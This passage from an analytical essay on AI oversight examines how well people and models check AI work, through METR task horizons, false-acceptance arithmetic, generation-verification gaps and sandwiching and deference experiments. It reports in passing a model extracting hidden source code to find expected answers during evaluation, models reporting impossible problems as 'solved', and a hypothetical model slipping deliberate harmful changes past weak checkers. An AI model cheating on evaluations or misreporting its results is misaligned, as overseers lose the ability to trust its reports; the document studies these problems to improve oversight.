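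Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Saying that people can check tasks "ten times longer" than they can do would be ambiguous in the same way.

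Writing for METR, one of the method's main developers described further limits. An AI's horizon depends on the kind of task, and horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also can't estimate a 99% horizon, which is closer to what a safety-critical job demands. That would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

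The most important limit of METR's horizon for a study of checking may be that a program scores the standard tasks, so the horizon measures AI's ability to produce mainly in work that is easy to check. Models do worse when people have to judge the results. For its November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own researchers to assess. The researchers found none of them useful, although Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam compared such company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).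 At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation, which relied on models' scores on a separate index.

Automatic scoring can fail as well. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. On one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If a scoring program accepts such a submission, this checking error makes the model look better at producing than it is.

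### A matching curve for checking

The same method could measure how well people check. Researchers would give checkers finished attempts at tasks of known length, half of them correct, and a fixed amount of time to judge each one. Let *c*(*h*) be the share of correct verdicts on tasks that take a person *h* hours to do. Guessing would be right half the time, so 50% can't serve as the threshold here. A natural choice is 75%, halfway between guessing and perfection. The checking horizon is the task length at which *c*(*h*) falls to 75%.

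People's producing horizon depends on how much time they have. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, so roughly half of such people would finish an eight-hour task within eight hours, leaving aside those who never finish. Their 50% producing horizon, given eight hours, is therefore about eight hours. Suppose the same people can check tasks of up to 32 hours in that time. Their checking horizon is then four times their producing horizon, so the gap is a factor of four. To learn whether they can oversee an AI, one would compare their 32-hour checking horizon with the AI's producing horizon, at whatever reliability the job requires.

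GDPval gives a rough idea of the scale. If 109 minutes is enough to check 404 minutes of work, then a person could check about 30 hours of work in an eight-hour day, and a 40-hour task would need nearly 11 hours of checking. These estimates hold only if the ratio stays the same for longer tasks. They also depend on 109 minutes being enough to reach the right verdict, which GDPval didn't test.

METR's published horizons measure how well AI produces work, but not how well people check it. Its experiments still generate much of what a checking study would need, since six runs on each task will often include both successes and failures, and the scoring program supplies the ground truth. Researchers could hide the scores and ask programmers to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The main expense would be the programmers' time. Estimating a success rate of 75% to within five percentage points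 takes about 290 independent verdicts. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes and $86 per review, those verdicts would take more than 520 hours and cost about $25,000 for each band of task length, and checking week-long tasks would cost far more.

To convert a success rate into a single task length, Nguyen and Fithian assume that success always falls as tasks get longer. That is plausible for producing work, but it can fail for checking it. Cole's long search led to a result that is quick to check, while an argument written in an afternoon may contain a mistake that takes days to find. A curve of checking success that covered both kinds of work could rise and fall with task length, and it would have no single checking horizon. Researchers would need separate curves for work with short certificates, work that a person can check in parts, and work that only makes sense as a whole.

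Even within one kind of work, a single percentage can hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If checking varies in the same way, a checker who is right 75% of the time may reliably catch some types of fault and miss nearly all of the others. A model that learned to produce the types the checker misses would then get past that checker almost every time.

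### How much wrong work gets through

Three numbers determine how much of an AI's accepted work is wrong: the share of its outputs that are correct (*q*), the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts (*t*), and the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts (*f*), which is the false acceptance rate.

Out of *N* outputs, *qN* are correct and the checker accepts *qtN* of those. The other (1 − *q*)*N* are wrong, and the checker accepts (1 − *q*)*fN* of them. Dividing the accepted wrong outputs by all accepted outputs gives

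$$\text{share of accepted work that is wrong} = \frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qt}$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. The checker approves 855 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, so about 4.5% of the 895 approved outputs are wrong. If the checker instead accepts 70% of the wrong outputs, 70 of the 925 approved outputs are wrong, or about 7.6%.

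If *t* equals *f*, both cancel out of the formula and the share is 1 − *q*, the same as with no checking. Whether a checker accepts 95% or 20% of both correct and incorrect work, 10% of the approved work is wrong. The stricter checker's rejections are unrelated to the quality of the work, though that checker may look more careful.

Both rates are necessary, because it is easy to improve one while worsening the other. For example, a checker can reduce *f* to zero by rejecting everything, but this also reduces *t* to zero.

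The formula also shows that the time ratio can make worse checkers look more productive. The earlier calculation for GPT-5 assumed that experts always recognised whether a deliverable was good enough. If they instead accepted 95% of the good ones and 40% of the others, they would redo less work, and their apparent speed-up would rise from 1.12 to about 1.5. But about 40% of the deliverables they accepted would not be good enough.

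### Good results without working oversight

The table applies the formula to several invented cases. The first row describes the overseers who worked within their limit in the earlier programming example.

| Outputs that are correct (*q*) | Correct work accepted (*t*) | Wrong work accepted (*f*) | Accepted work that is wrong | Wrong without any checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 10% | 6.6% | 40% |
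| 90% | 95% | 40% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 0.95% | 1% |

The last row has the best results, with less than 1% of the approved work wrong, even though its checker misses nine errors in ten, which is close to the worst rate in the table. The low error rate is due almost entirely to the model, which rarely makes a mistake. The overseers in the first row catch a far larger share of errors, but the share of their approved work that is wrong is seven times as high.

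Rewriting the formula as odds separates the two contributions. Among accepted outputs, the ratio of wrong to correct is

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{f}{t}$$

The first factor depends only on the model, and the second describes what the checker does with the model's work. *f*/*t* is 0 for a perfect checker and 1 for one who adds nothing. It is about 0.11 for the overseers in the first row and 0.95 for those in the last. An organisation that reports only how much of its approved work turned out to be wrong has measured the product of the two factors, and can't tell which of them kept the number low.

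The difference matters when the model or its task changes. Suppose a company gives the 99% model a new kind of task, and it is right only 70% of the time. If the checker still accepts 90% of wrong work and 95% of correct work, the share of approved work that is wrong rises from 0.95% to 29%. A checker who accepted only 10% of wrong work would have kept that share to about 4%. A model that deliberately made a few harmful changes would be even more dangerous, because its overall success rate might barely fall.

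The percentage of verdicts that are right can mislead in the same way. The checker in the last row gives the right verdict 94% of the time, but the deference baseline, the accuracy of a person who always accepts the AI's answer, is 99% here.

Measuring the false acceptance rate *f* directly requires outputs that researchers know are wrong, and good models produce few wrong outputs. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs from a model that is right 99% of the time, about 10 are wrong. If the checker accepts 9 of those 10, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%.

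Mistakes in the ground truth distort the result further. If the researchers mislabel 2% of the same 1,000 outputs, they will label about 30 as wrong, although about 20 of those are correct. An excellent checker, who accepts 95% of correct work and only 10% of wrong work, will rightly accept most of those 20 and so appear to miss two thirds of the errors. With experts who agree as little as GDPval's did, the distortion could be much worse.

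Researchers can get around the shortage by planting errors in correct work, which gives them as many errors as they want in known places. But planted errors may be easier to spot than those a capable model makes, in which case the measured *f* will be too low. Collecting a model's real mistakes avoids that bias, but only if someone can find the mistakes that the checkers missed.

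## What do models' scores for answering, judging and criticising show?

Measuring a checker's errors is much easier when the checker is a language model, because researchers can run it on thousands of tasks and choose tasks where a program can determine the right answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to compare how well a model answers questions, judges its own answers, and describes their flaws.

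Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in the video game Minecraft. The same model learned to answer, judge and criticise, so anything it could use when answering should also have been available when judging and criticising.

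Saunders and colleagues also tested the models on four artificial tasks that a program could mark. The tasks were adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering reading-comprehension questions from the RACE dataset, and solving 3-SAT puzzles. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the solver must choose values that satisfy every condition.

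### Three abilities on one scale

Answers, yes-or-no verdicts and written criticisms have no common unit, so Saunders and colleagues asked how much the verdicts and the criticisms would each improve the model's answers.

G, the baseline, is the average quality of a single answer. For D, the model writes N answers to the same question and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The researchers keep the answer with the lowest estimate, and D is the average quality of the answers they keep. For C, the model instead writes a critique of each answer, and a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The researchers keep the answer with the mildest valid criticism. This procedure is called best-of-N, and the main results use N = 2.

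Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and gets two independent tries. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. The judge matters only in the other 48% of cases, when exactly one is right. If it picks the right one in a share *a* of those cases, the accuracy of the chosen answers is

$$0.36 + 0.48a$$

A judge that picks at random stays at 60%, and a perfect judge reaches 84%. A judge that reaches 72% is halfway between them, which means it chooses correctly in three out of four mixed pairs.

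If critiques brought the same model to 66%, then G would be 60, C 66 and D 72. The "GD gap" (D minus G) would be 12 points, and the "GC gap" (C minus G) and "CD gap" (D minus C) would each be 6. A positive CD gap means that selecting answers by the model's bare verdicts gives better answers than selecting them by its critiques.

With this method, the judge always compares answers to the same question, so it can't score higher by recognising which questions are hard. But the amount the judge can add depends on how often the generator is already right. With two tries, the most the judge can add is 25 points for a model that is right half the time, and less than 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. The GD gap may therefore shrink simply because the model has become better at answering.

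D also measures only ranking. A judge that approved every answer but scored the correct ones slightly higher would have a perfect D and a false acceptance rate of 100%.

### What the 2022 measurements found

The GD and GC gaps were positive except on tasks the models could not do at all. A judge can't improve the results when there are no good answers to choose from.

The CD gap was less consistent. It was positive for summarisation and 3-SAT, and negative for addition and RACE. In summarisation it stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as models improved, while on RACE it seemed to grow.

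Saunders and colleagues suspected that a negative CD gap, which oddly suggests that a model can describe flaws it can't detect, came from the way they measured C. A model can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in, and the person or program checking the critique then reveals whether the guess was right. The model gets no such help when it gives a verdict.

Critiques could have a real advantage too. If nobody knows about a common type of security hole, human labels can't teach a model to mark code containing it as flawed. But the model's critique might still point out the hole, and a person could then confirm it.

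The results for summaries are harder to interpret because the ground truth came from human labellers. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. This could mean that the stronger models wrote better summaries or that their flaws were harder to spot. In another experiment in the same paper, labellers found more flaws when they could see AI-written critiques. Labellers also agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared two answers.

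### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

The positive CD gap in summarisation means that some information about quality affected the model's verdicts but not its critiques. This matters to a human overseer because an assistant helps most by naming a specific bug that the overseer can confirm, as in Leike's example of the code base. If a model reports only that a program has an 87% chance of being faulty, an overseer who can't find the fault has to trust the number or ignore it.

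The gap would also matter in training. If people reward outputs for which the model offers no convincing critique, they will not penalise flaws that the model detects but does not describe.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model could have explained more. Saunders and colleagues suggested that it might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries were often flawed, without finding a flaw in the summary itself. Some correct judgements are also hard to put into words, as a person may see that a smile is insincere but be unable to say why.

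People made better choices when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, or when they saw only the critique that the model rated most helpful out of eight. Neither method seemed to match the model's own verdicts, so having only one critique to draw on explains only part of the gap.

Recent models show the opposite problem. Their written replies may point out a flaw in a question even when their verdicts don't. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one physically impossible. Each reply had to report "solved" or "cannot solve". Three of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved".

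In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, disregarded the reading and marked the problem as solved. An engineer reading the reply would see the warning, but software that reads only the status would miss it.

These models were checking a question rather than a finished answer, so this isn't a CD gap in the original sense, but it does show that models can notice more than their verdicts reflect. When Yang and Wang replaced the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect, three of four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones.

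### When a model can improve on its own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference between D and G more generally, as the generation-verification gap. In the experiments, a model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored every one, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. The paper also defines a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the distance to a perfect score. In the earlier example, the judge gained 12 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is 30%.

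On mathematics problems, almost every method of judging produced no positive gap for the smallest models. For some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

Sudoku gave a more surprising result, because only the largest models could check their own answers reliably enough to improve their scores, even though a completed 4-by-4 grid is easy to check. Each row, column and block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers with its own checks added 17 points. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering.

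A gap can also be positive when a model hasn't examined its work. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts a majority vote as a form of verification, so a gap exists if the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. With three independent tries, a vote would raise the earlier model's accuracy from 60% to at least 65% without any of the answers being inspected.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer to testing real checking. Three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step, while human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right in its solutions. The paper interprets this as evidence that checking tends to be easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would get the same share in both, since it would be right about every correct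 step and wrong about every incorrect one. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim that the models beat this deference baseline.

A model with a positive gap on average may still be a poor judge of the problems it finds hardest. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared questions where a model could repair a faulty response with questions where it could not. The model then chose between two responses from a smaller model, only one of which had fixed the fault. It chose less accurately on the questions where its own repairs had failed.

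### Training one ability without the other

Models' skills at producing and checking answers don't always improve together. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some small models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how accurately the models judged a different model's solutions.

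| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in judging answers. Results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. Learning to judge did improve solving, and across six mathematics tests, models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve.

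Developers can use this connection to train better models. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its training alternates between improving the checks and using them to improve the proofs, and an extra round of checking reduces how many errors the checker invents. Unless the checker is improved separately, the benefit soon disappears. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

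### The generative AI paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. The models wrote responses and also picked the correct response from a set of options. Crowd workers did the same choosing task, but the human-written responses came from the datasets. Crowd workers rated whether the human and model responses were correct. On 10 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing, and on seven of those, both models did.

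GPT-4 had particular trouble with subtle errors. When it chose between summaries of news articles, it was right every time if the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were close to the truth, while people's accuracy stayed high. The models also made mistakes about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked about it, said they had sketched only one design.

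This is consistent with the positive GD gaps because the paradox compares models with people. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable summaries 80% of the time, but the person picks the better of two summaries 95% of the time and the model only 85%. The model may well improve its summaries by judging them, even though it is a worse judge than a person who writes equally well.

The tests also favoured producing in one respect, because a writer needs only one of many acceptable summaries, while someone choosing between summaries has to deal with whatever errors the researchers put in. The results concern models from 2023, so GPT-4's 19% is weak evidence about current systems. More broadly, an AI's skill at producing may be poor evidence of its skill at checking. West and colleagues found that the two abilities were more closely linked in people than in GPT-4.

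### Why the gap for facts comes and goes

Facts are a special case, because a model without access to sources has nothing to work through when it checks a fact. Song and colleagues found almost no gap when they tested models on trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and judging its own answers added less than one percentage point.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that the gap depends on how often a fact appears in a model's training. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. At first the models could neither recall nor recognise the facts. With more training, they could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. After still more training, most could do both, which closed the gap.

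The gap could also reopen. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' recall collapsed while their recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

Leading commercial models showed a similar pattern for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of a 2013 basketball game about half the time. It accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. If one person proposed the correct score and another proposed an incorrect one, it would therefore accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the incorrect score about 2% of the time.

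Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia questions showed no gap because the models had seen those facts so often that they could recall them as well as recognise them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. It may have seen many of the facts too rarely to learn either to recall or to recognise them. The judging task was also harder because the model had to reject its own mistakes, which are likely to be the wrong answers it rates most plausible.

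### From models to people

These experiments can show whether a model's assessments of its own work are useful to an overseer, and how much of what the model detects appears in a form people can check. But they can't show the limit of what people can check. Someone checking a basketball score can look it up, so their success depends much more on the available records than on how often they have seen the score.

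The experiment closest to human oversight had one model judge another's answers. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator. If people behave like a judge of fixed ability, their choices will add less as AI improves. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that are harder to detect, though part of it may be because a stronger generator leaves less room for improvement.

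Researchers could give people the same test, for example by showing programmers pairs of programs from a model that is right 60% of the time and asking them to choose the better one. If the chosen programs were right 66% of the time, the programmers would have achieved a quarter of the improvement possible with perfect choices. The model's own judge, at 72%, would have achieved half.

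## How well do people check answers they could not have produced?

To test how well people check work that is beyond them, researchers need someone else who knows the right answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts then judge how close they came.

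One of Cotra's examples was translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages would first train the model as well as they could. People who knew only one of the languages would then try to match that result, perhaps with a dictionary. In another example, people who couldn't program would supervise a model that wrote short functions.

Cotra agreed with a commenter on the post that the non-experts must train the model without the experts or any data from them. Otherwise the method would rely on help that nobody can give once models surpass every expert. The commenter thought there was an 80% chance that a general solution would first need major conceptual progress. Cotra was more hopeful, and saw no particular reason why the same techniques, if they worked in several fields and for groups of differing ability, would stop working when a model became slightly better than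 the best human.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022. Ten people answered four-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Five of them worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

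| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model therefore beat both the model and unaided people. The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored so well alone (84% and 89%) that the model could barely help them. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, although their accuracy barely improved over time. They also became overconfident. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

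Participants thought their ways of questioning the model had helped. On exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before an answer, or put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. A quotation is a little like the certificates described earlier, because the reader can confirm in seconds that it is in the text, even if its meaning is debatable.

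### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, longer conversations might have been expected to lead to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

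The transcripts don't prove this, since people probably talk for longer about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that deference could account for the whole result. Suppose that people either know an answer for certain or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to every other question, and it is right 57% of the time on those too, their score is

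$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.755$$

Bowman and colleagues measured 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably worse on the questions people didn't know. Still, a team can score much higher than either member without anyone checking any answers.

The benefit of this strategy shrinks as the model improves. Let *k* be the share of questions on which people rely on their own knowledge, *a* their accuracy on those questions, and *m* the model's accuracy on all questions. The team's advantage over the model alone is

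$$ka + (1-k)m - m = k(a-m)$$

With *k* at 43% and *a* at 100%, people raise the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time by 18 points, and that of a model that is right 95% of the time by 2 points. If people are right only 90% of the time when they think they know the answer, they lower the second model's accuracy.

The story questions are better evidence of real checking. Recchia and colleagues found no link on these questions between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer. Participants hadn't had time to read the whole story, so they had less knowledge of their own to rely on, and they could look up the model's claims in the story.

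### Questions that few people can answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions hard enough that people would do little better than guess. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes the smaller one in full. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and answered again. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

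Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. They overturned 72 of the 192 wrong answers but, judging from their overall score, also rejected about 100 of the 576 right ones. Half of the participants had first read arguments the model wrote for both options. They caught more of the wrong answers than the other half did, but their overall accuracy was not clearly better (73% against 69%).

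In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so these had little to do with checking. In another 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. This looks like real checking, but according to the extended version, looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose errors were consistent.

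### Twenty minutes of research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them more, and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. One question offered two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single Lojban word.

Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read a full written answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

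GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. After about 16 hours of research each, they were on average no more accurate than someone who had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them. A review of 106 earlier experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, similarly found that when an AI was better than people at a task, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

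The research helped people a little to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong. But on average, they were still more confident in a wrong answer after trying to verify it than before.

Two biases may affect how people check answers. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' notes suggest how confirmation bias might operate. One person, who had become more confident in a wrong answer to a medical question, explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

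That reasoning is not foolish in itself. Suppose someone starts out 75% confident, and that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If they find none, they should become about 83% confident. If they find one, they should drop to 27%. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence should therefore fall, from 75% to about 60%. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they seem to have treated finding nothing as stronger evidence than it was. (With only 12 wrong answers in the experiment, it is also possible that the easiest sources to find happened to point the wrong way.)

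GPT-4's research questions did not solve the problem. Experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was still only 55%.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods with laypeople and two-choice questions, and they caution that the bias may be weaker with better methods or expert judges. Two-choice questions also make it easier than usual to find the right answer, because rejecting the wrong option leaves only the right one. Someone who rejects a paragraph in a report still doesn't know what should replace it.

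### Experts and skilled non-experts on GPQA

Web access can be of little help to people working outside their field. GPQA (Rein et al., 2024) is a set of 448 four-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would have given them 25%. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems that they identified in retrospect.

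When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, a 198-question subset. The leading models now score above 90%. The comparison with people is imperfect, because Diamond includes only questions that both expert reviewers had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered incorrectly. GPQA also measured whether people could *find* an answer, and they might do better with a model's worked solution. But someone who gets 34% by their own research has little basis for overruling a model that gets 90%. Without the answer key, individual experts may no longer be able to serve as the more capable judges in a sandwiching experiment on these questions either.

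### Checking what an agent did

People increasingly need to check records of actions rather than answers to exam questions. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one task from the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. Anyone could have looked up the price, so the hard part was spotting one invented number in a long log of text and screenshots.

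The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though the two sets of tasks differed. People who approved a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly.

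For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the log, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. When participants wrongly approved a result, their confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

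The accuracy result looks even weaker in the detailed figures, which imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong results with each interface. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because nobody using it rejected a correct result, while two people using the old one did.

Even so, these participants did much better than the deference baseline, which was 50% because half of the results were wrong. They were also free to use the web, and many did the task themselves. Unlike people judging surgery or Lojban, they had the advantage of being able to produce the answer.

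A clear explanation can lead people to miss more errors if it comes from the same kind of system that made the errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an AI-written explanation. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs did about as well as those with the whole article, but people with explanations missed more errors. This was a hard test of explanations, because the prompt had told the model to justify every fact, including the false ones.

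### Whether expertise helps

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts avoid these problems. It recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed questions in an area where they had published, and AI systems wrote research reports in response. The specialists then judged individual claims from the reports. The researchers had mixed in claims whose truth they already knew, and they told the specialists that full pay depended on passing such tests.

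The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 were false. The researchers had altered those 120 to contain the sort of error that models make. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted more than a quarter of the false ones. They were working in their own specialties, but a single claim in such a report can take hours to check properly.

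The specialists judged better when they had competing evidence to weigh. An AI agent checked the same claims, and the specialists reconsidered their verdicts where it disagreed. In the first round, either the specialist or the agent, but not both, was right on 63 hidden claims. The agent was right on 40 of them, so always siding with it would have given the correct verdict on 63%. The specialists' revised verdicts were correct on 51, or 81%. This is good evidence that they were really checking, because they accepted most of the agent's corrections and rejected most of its mistakes. On another 16 claims both were wrong, and all 16 verdicts stayed wrong. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%, though part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims several times.

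In medicine, experience has only partly protected experts from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have missed the difference. All the radiologists read mammograms professionally, and many of their errors were on images they could probably have rated correctly without help.

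Doctors can also defer too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Either the physicians overruled good answers or they didn't get those answers from the model.

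Experts sometimes notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Given one planted error and one correct assessment, they agreed less with the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

### How an experiment can tell checking from deference

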